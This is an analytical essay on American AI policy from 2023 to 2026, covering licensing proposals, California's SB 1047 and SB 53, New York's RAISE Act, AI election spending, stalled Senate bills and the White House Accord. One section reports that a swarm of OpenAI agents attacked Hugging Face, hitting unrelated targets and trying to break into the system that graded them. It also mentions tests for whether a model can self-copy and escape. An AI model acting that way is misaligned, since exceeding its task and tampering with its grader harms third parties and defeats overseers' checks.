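On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of ability and withdraw the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. Developers would have to test, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape from their computers, and would be audited by outside experts.

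Such an agency could easily come to depend on the companies it licensed. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant companies, which have their own interests. Senator John Kennedy did nearly this at the hearing when he asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman replied that he loved his current job, but offered to recommend other people. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that such capture need not be corrupt, and that groups other than AI companies might capture the agency, since teachers, lawyers, health care providers and media companies may all want to protect their work from AI.

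Altman asked the senators not to slow down start-ups or open-source projects. Six days later, OpenAI wrote that models below a high capability threshold should not need licences or audits. Like the threshold in President Biden's order, this exemption would have spared small companies but not a competitor about to catch up. The proposal also fits badly with the distraction argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed, in which executives advocate self-regulation.

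Congress never passed a licensing law, so OpenAI's request for one placed no burden on the company. In private, OpenAI was already asking officials in Brussels for lighter regulatory obligations. By May 2025 Altman was arguing against prior approval in public too. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how a European-style approval process would affect America's position in the AI race, Altman said it would be "disastrous". The companies' positions on bills that had a real chance of becoming law are better evidence of what they wanted.

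### California's SB 1047

The first such bill was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. Its three sponsors responded to its defeat in a joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). One sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is the lobbying arm of the organisation behind the extinction statement, so the extinction framing is much more directly connected to this bill than to Europe's AI Act.

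The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) turns the fear of extinction into a definition of "critical harm" that a court could apply. The definition covers mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covers mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from acts by a model under limited human oversight that would be serious crimes if a person committed them. Other harms of comparable severity also count.

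The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, developers had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how they would test for critical harm and when they would shut the model down. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year.

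California's attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. Developers were also responsible for copies of their models, including versions that other people had modified cheaply. This mattered most to companies such as Meta that publish their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), because anyone can then download and alter the model.

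OpenAI publicly opposed the bill on 21 August 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI instead. Google and Meta objected in letters to Wiener, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it through the summer. The start-up investor Y Combinator had organised an opposition letter from start-ups in June. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and asked for a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), dated 22 August.

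Anthropic took a middle position. In July it offered to support the bill if legislators made several changes, including dropping a proposed state agency and preventing the attorney general from suing over poor precautions before any harm had occurred. In August a committee replaced the agency with a smaller board and limited penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. On the day OpenAI declared its opposition, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though it was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have been covered by the bill, gave clearer support on 26 August, though he described the decision as a "tough call".

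Two of the three leading developers whose heads had signed the extinction statement, OpenAI and Google, opposed or criticised a binding law that exempted almost all their smaller rivals. The third accepted it hesitantly after helping to weaken it. The capture argument could still hold if OpenAI wanted a federal agency it could influence and disliked a state law with large penalties. That is plausible, but it would mean OpenAI wanted control over the rules more than a barrier against competitors.

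In September, more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. Some of them worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and were acting against their employers' positions, which makes it harder to attribute the warnings to corporate strategy.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He argued that a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks, while a small specialised model that might be equally dangerous would face none, which could give the public a "false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on more evidence of what AI systems could do, but did not think California should wait for a catastrophe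 before acting.

Newsom's first objection was that the bill let small developers off too easily, which should surprise anyone worried that it would shut them out. Opponents in the start-up world feared that, even if the bill exempted small companies, liability for modified copies would stop Meta and others from publishing the free models that start-ups build on.

Newsom's preference for regulating uses over models resembles the position France, Germany and Italy had taken a year earlier. He also cited more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous month on specific, known risks of AI. Some Democrats in Congress went further in their criticism. Representative Zoe Lofgren complained in August that SB 1047 was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrated ones such as discrimination. After the bill was amended, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024)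 still saw "substantial problems" with its basic design.

In this case, an argument that critics usually make against AI companies helped the companies defeat a binding law. Lofgren and Newsom may have meant it sincerely, but the veto did nothing for people harmed by biased software, since Newsom could have signed SB 1047 along with the other bills. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, and it is hard to tell how much the stated reasons mattered compared with that opposition.

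### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of academics would help California write better rules. The group's report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener built a second bill, SB 53, around that recommendation, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December only after legislators accepted changes that replaced most of the text with California's approach.

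| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force January 2026) | RAISE Act as amended (in force January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in SB 53 |
| Harm covered | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | As in SB 53 |
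| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Dropped | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year | Dropped | Not required |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish, with redactions | Write, follow and publish, with redactions | Write, follow and publish, with redactions |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
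| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | No new protection |
| Largest fine | 10% of the training's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The new laws dropped the clauses that could have stopped a developer from releasing a model or given outsiders a right to inspect it, and kept mostly a duty to disclose. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, the leading developers had already agreed to publish safety plans, so the laws required little that they had not promised. The laws' main effect is to make those promises enforceable. A developer that ignores its own published plan can now be fined, whereas before it risked only embarrassment.

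The companies' attitudes shifted as the text of the bills changed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Meta called the bill a positive step. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in August asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. After the signing, OpenAI welcomed the law as a step towards consistency with federal rules. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke favourably of the RAISE Act after Hochul secured the changes. Andreessen Horowitz remained critical and still wanted Congress to set the rules.

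### Who pays under SB 53?

The effect on small competitors depends on two numbers, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. A common way to estimate the computation needed to train a language model is to multiply six by the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. Here are three invented developers:

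| Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Training operations | Annual revenue | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 1 trillion | 50 trillion | 3 × 10²⁶ | $10 billion | All |
| Start-up | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $10 million | None |
| University laboratory | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | $2 billion (whole university) | None |

The start-up's model would need sixteen times as much computation to reach the threshold, and the university's would need about 1,200 times as much. The university earns well over $500 million, but revenue matters only for a developer that has crossed the computing threshold.

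Suppose again that full compliance costs $5 million a year. The frontier developer pays 0.05% of its revenue and the other two pay nothing. The start-up is also unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, because 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, fourteen times its revenue. This estimate assumes that it rents Nvidia H100s, a chip widely used for training in 2024, for $2 an hour each and runs them at 40% of their top speed, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If investors gave the start-up the money, it would have to publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it would not need a full safety plan.

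The burden is heavier for a medium-sized company. With revenue of $600 million and a model above the threshold, it would pay 0.8% of its revenue, sixteen times the frontier developer's share. That is hardly enough to drive it out of a business in which a single training run costs over $100 million. As computing prices fall, more companies will cross the threshold unless California raises it, and the law requires officials to recommend updates every year. A start-up that modifies someone else's very large model could arguably become a frontier developer without training much itself, because the law counts the computation used in the original training.

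The revenue threshold also exempts some companies that could be dangerous. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars by the time SB 53 passed but had no product. A company like that could train a very capable model and have to publish only the short report. Legislators accepted this gap to avoid burdening young companies, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the capture argument were right.

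The later law's penalties are small even for the frontier developer, whose maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is less than it earns in an hour. At the same chip prices, its model would cost about $420 million to train, so under SB 1047 a first violation could have cost it up to $42 million and a repeat violation up to $126 million. OpenAI and Google therefore had a financial reason to prefer the later law, whatever they thought about the danger.

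### The money in the 2026 elections

After losing the argument over whether states should regulate frontier models, part of the industry tried to change who makes the laws. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws such as SB 53.

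Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to the political network Leading the Future. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Citation Needed's tracker, *Leading the Future*, lists $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent on 50 races. The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's, and the company's staff were divided. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI employees revolted.

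A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave the network's parent organisation, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, on the condition that neither donation be used to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). But Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic's money for educational work can free other donors' money for campaigning. The restriction did not apply to Anthropic's employees. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists gifts of about $3.2 million from them to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. By 22 October the network had spent $23.3 million on 14 races.

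The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Manhattan district. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, more than a fifth of its spending on all races, and Public First spent $13.2 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but it is hard to tell from the result what voters thought of his law, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to WYSU (2026), but Leading the Future did not target him. The spending against Bores may have been meant to frighten other legislators, but it also provoked people such as the investor Jacob Eliosoff, who told Curi that he began donating to candidates open to regulation because he didn't want politicians to be afraid to speak.

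In the general election, Leading the Future mostly avoided close contests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. The main exception was about $5 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Counting smaller groups, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that candidates backed by the two industries' super PACs won all their safe races, but most of the super PACs' money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

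Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, called the results a success for advocates of regulation, but thought it unclear how strongly AI had affected the races for Congress. In a poll they cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. The donations still show that "the AI companies" cannot be treated as one actor. The president of OpenAI and the investors who had fought SB 1047 paid to replace even the mild state laws with a national one of their choosing, while Anthropic and its employees paid to defend and strengthen those state laws.

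### Which kind of capture?

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry might capture policymaking. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The history of these bills fits that concern much better than the popular account, in which companies obtain strict rules to keep out competitors.

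Fifteen of the experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and thirteen named advocacy. Altman's testimony is an example of agenda-setting, because it led senators to discuss licences for future models at a hearing that could have been about the products OpenAI was already selling. The letters to Wiener and Newsom and the election spending are advocacy. Nine experts mentioned information management, meaning control over what officials know. SB 53 leaves developers much of that control, because they write their own safety plans, test their own models and may redact trade secrets. Seven experts named the influence that comes from high status. An example is a senator asking a chief executive to consider running his own regulator.

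Ten experts mentioned academic capture, but the evidence for it here is thinner. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly opposed SB 1047 while running a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz had funded, and then helped lead Newsom's group of academics. But the group recommended transparency rules that Andreessen Horowitz did not want. The interviews record what experts believed about industry influence, so they cannot show how much any channel of influence changed a law.

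Companies helped weaken the laws. The clearest evidence is SB 1047, which legislators amended in August 2024 at Anthropic's request. The companies' influence on the later changes is less certain, because both governors had their own reasons to want milder laws, including the fear that companies would move away. Most ambitious bills also lose clauses before they are signed, regardless of who lobbies.

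The extinction framing still deserves much of the credit for these laws. People who feared extinction helped to sponsor SB 1047, Newsom's veto led to the academics' report, the report led to SB 53, and New York then copied much of California's text. Without that campaign, California might eventually have regulated frontier models anyway, as Europe did, but no other group was pressing so hard for it. The campaigners got laws on catastrophic risk, but without most of the restrictions they wanted. In July 2026, less than a year after endorsing a law that requires little besides transparency, Anthropic called transparency alone "insufficient".

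## What did Washington do when extinction warnings reached the general public in 2026?

While California and New York were passing laws on catastrophic risk, Congress passed none. Pressure on Congress grew suddenly in September 2026, when millions of Americans learned within a few days that some of the people who build AI think it might kill everyone. Defenders of the extinction framing would expect binding rules to follow, while critics such as Kayser-Bril would expect promises that the companies could break without penalty. The episode is a good test of both predictions, though an accident at OpenAI that had alarmed officials shortly before complicates it.

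### An attack, a resignation and an essay

The accident involved AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an investigation on 26 August.

Amodei (2026) wrote a few weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei runs Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, so he had a commercial reason to dwell on the story, but he added that similar, milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company.

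The extinction warning came in the second week of September, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligent system under human control. Many people saw this as either a public relations disaster or an advertisement for Anthropic's coming share sale.

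Estimates like Hubinger's had circulated for years; Geoffrey Hinton, for example, had put the figure at 10% to 20%. Axios attributed the shock to the new audience. Inside a lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but most people hear it as they would a 10% chance that the plane they are about to board will crash.

Amodei published his essay on the weekend of 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly aligned swarm would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a catastrophic risk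 under California's law, but well short of extinction.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
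3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

He called this "pacing" and distinguished it from a halt to training. He also thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to his pacing proposal.

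The second step has a legal problem, since antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Gold (2026) reported on 17 September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that some senators had already tried to provide it. Critics who worry about regulatory capture have good reason to watch such an exemption closely, because an agreement among the leading companies to slow down could also protect their lead.

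### What Congress attempted

President Trump responded on 14 September by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. A day later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the industry's fears were overstated. He said companies could "self-police" and that America would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium. Both statements appear in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), which found that none of the many proposed bills had enough support to pass.

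| Proposal | Main requirements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (Senate) | The Energy Department tests advanced models for risks including loss of control | The sponsors pressed for a vote in September and did not get one before the election |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft (Senate) | A duty of care; government power to block unsafe models; override of state AI laws | Talks had stalled by 29 September |
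| FRONTIER Act, by Obernolte and Trahan (House) | Developers publish safety frameworks; three-year override of state laws on AI development | Trahan proposed a weaker override in November |
| Lieu–Moran bill (House) | A "kill switch" in powerful models; the Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown | No vote before the election |
| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | A kill switch that the developer controls | Rand Paul objected on 16 September |
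| Sanders–Casar bill (both chambers) | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on the most advanced systems | Little chance in a Republican Congress |
| Warner's AI Risk Management and Security Act (Senate) | An AI Safety Board | Ted Cruz objected on 29 September |

The Senate draft mattered most because the majority leader, John Thune, was one of its three negotiators. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms, which Reuters obtained. The duty of care would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would have put into federal law roughly what California's legislators dropped after the veto of SB 1047. In exchange, states would have given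 up the power to write such laws themselves.

The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat among them, wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, described the bill as dealing with biological and nuclear threats. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the old disagreements about how far to go had returned. By the end of the month, both Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

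Cruz had scheduled a committee session before the August recess to amend and vote on AI legislation, but he cancelled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. This runs against the distraction hypothesis, because in this case a present harm displaced catastrophic risk from a committee's agenda.

Kennedy and Warner both tried to pass their bills by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, so their failures reveal little about how many senators agreed with them. In *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), The Express Tribune reported Paul's objection that Kennedy's mandate was so open-ended it might apply to search engines, or to software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because another study would cause delay. Kennedy's bill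 would have let the companies decide when to use the switch. A switch would also do little about a model that had already copied itself onto other people's computers. Warner's attempt failed two weeks later. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner did not expect Congress to return before the election.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar wrote the extinction framing into legislation more directly than anyone before them. Their bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first half of the definition is vague, because models already exceed people at some cognitive tasks, and a regulator could hardly test the second half directly. Developers would need approval from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence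 before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters. As with SB 1047, some employees wanted much stricter rules than their employers did.

### Where preemption stood in December

The Trump administration had been trying to override state AI laws for nine months when Coxon resigned. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts. In December 2025 an executive order created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The administration followed with a legislative framework in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked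 for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied each time that only Congress can override state laws, and Congress had not done so by the end of November.

In June, the White House offered to back bills on children's online safety, unauthorised digital replicas and age checks if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). The administration was using present harms, rather than fear of extinction, to make preemption more attractive.

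Colorado lost the most. Its 2024 act was the broadest American state law on discrimination by automated systems. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. The Justice Department answers to a president who calls extinction a hoax, so its suit is poor evidence for the distraction hypothesis. The xAI suit fits the critics' suspicions much better, since Musk had supported SB 1047 but his company fought a law on discrimination.

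The FRONTIER Act would affect different laws. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents, which are the subjects of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The bill grew out of a draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered in June. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and apply their general laws. The bill that deals most directly with catastrophic risk would therefore limit states' power over that risk while leaving them most of their power over present harms. Some safety advocates opposed it for that reason.

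On 19 November Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, called for "floor preemption", under which a state could keep any law more protective than the federal one. The Democrats' victory in both chambers will soon give her more influence, though Trump can still veto whatever they pass. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the victory to bring tougher oversight and possibly a federal standard, but not to end the patchwork of state laws.

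### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, who had just ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it carries no legal penalty. Its four layers of control are technical safeguards on the models, an internal team to monitor safety, an external auditor, and oversight by independent board members.

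The Accord gave no dates. The White House announced some on 3 December, after the companies met with the task force that supervises the agreement. The table follows the account in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What the companies promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
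| Technical controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal monitoring | Form a team | 31 December 2026 |
| External audit | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | "Aim" to hold a meeting of an independent committee | 31 January 2027 |

These promises are modest. A company meets the second deadline for technical controls by having internal standards, and the audit deadline by signing a contract, since there is no deadline for finishing the audit. An auditor who found a serious fault would have no power under the Accord to delay a release. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor describing the agreement as "nonbinding".

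In form, this is the self-regulation that critics predicted. Each company appoints its own monitors and hires its own auditor, and its board reviews the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves.

The indispensability argument, which critics use to explain such deference, fits less well because it depends on officials being frightened. Trump and Johnson deferred to the companies while denying that the danger existed. Johnson had recommended self-policing two weeks before the signing, citing competition with China. Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had dismissed talk of extinction, got the same light terms as Anthropic, so a company evidently did not have to warn of the danger to be trusted to regulate itself.

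The administration had spent nine months attacking state laws and was unlikely to be preparing a strict federal one. Without the warnings, there would probably have been no Accord or any other agreement, so they seem to have produced a little more oversight than Washington would otherwise have asked for.

The Accord may have relieved pressure for a law. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Johnson, who attended, promised "steady hands" and no legislation. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety, and seemed to treat the matter as closed. But the Accord did not by itself cause the Senate talks to collapse, because Everett and Gold reported the standstill several hours before the signing. Senators had known for two weeks that Trump was summoning the companies, so the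 prospect of a deal could have weakened their resolve, though the disagreement over testing began before then.

Amodei signed the Accord and told reporters it was only "a start". The text allows for later laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. So far, the companies that asked for binding rules have accepted voluntary ones that place very little burden on them.

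### Does pacing suit Anthropic?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei's proposals were never meant to burden Anthropic much. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that every one of his proposals benefits Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors when he suggested slowing AI development. Amodei wants the government to require competitors to undergo the tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf expects the company to revise any proposal that gets in its way, and adds that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares. Karpf would rather see regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

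Amodei's own essay gives some support for this. In it, he promises developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays in the lead. That makes it odd that Altman and Musk, who were behind, welcomed the idea, though doing so did not commit them to it.

Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to make the first step compulsory and said the second might need their help. Karpf's comparison with banking is still a good one. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, and Karpf points out that they are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited by a company has no such backing.

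In November, Amodei answered part of this criticism by asking for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without people), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Karpf's objection applies well to the first three, since Anthropic already does much of what they describe. It applies less well to the speed limits, because Anthropic's business plan depends on automating AI research and a strict limit would hurt it as much as anyone. But a bill that bans only "full" self-improvement might permit everything Anthropic intends to do.

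OpenAI made a rival proposal on 30 November. Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that the limits would be measured by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

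Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each word in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is attractive because it is a single number, and because models that predict text better have generally been more capable at other things.

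Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay below the limit while its models became more dangerous. Perplexity also doesn't reflect how many copies of a model work together, although a swarm carried out the Hugging Face attack.

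Kaplan's objections are to the proposed measure, rather than to the idea of limits. Enforcement is a bigger problem, because an agreement among developers binds only those who accept it. Brockman had also given millions of dollars to a political network that wants to override state AI laws. Someone who opposes state laws but supports limits agreed among companies may prefer that companies set the limits. Karpf suspects this of the whole industry.

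### Two models withdrawn in June

The federal government had already shown that it could compel AI companies to act. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until 1 July. A June executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release, and had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts the Anthropic case and concludes that the United States had a licensing system in practice.

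The formal basis for the withdrawal was national security. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and officials can apply them to a product without deciding whether it might cause human extinction.

Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview's hacking ability may have contributed to the withdrawal, which came three days after the company released a model of the same class to the public. An official who wanted to treat that model as sensitive technology could have quoted Anthropic's warnings. But the only evidence for this is the timing, and there are other explanations. After Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, officials may have been more willing to act against it than against a friendlier company. The request to OpenAI also suggests that officials were responding to what the newest models could do, regardless of who had described it.

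Whatever the motive, the case weakens the claim that warnings of danger protect the companies that issue them. Anthropic lost its best products for almost three weeks under a power the government already had. That power also helps explain Trump's attitude in September, when he wrote that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" A president with that much discretion has little reason to want a statute that would define it. The disadvantage for everyone else is secrecy. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Trahan, promoting her own bill, said that responsibility for AI safety should be visible to the public and not "buried inside the national security apparatus".

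### Words and incidents

The politicians who acted in September often cited the Hugging Face attack rather than the warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced their bill in 2025. When they pressed for a vote, they wrote in a letter that swarms of rogue agents breaking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The December statement on the Accord has the same emphasis. It says the companies' controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). This wording describes what happened to Hugging Face, so even a president who considered extinction a hoax could agree to it.

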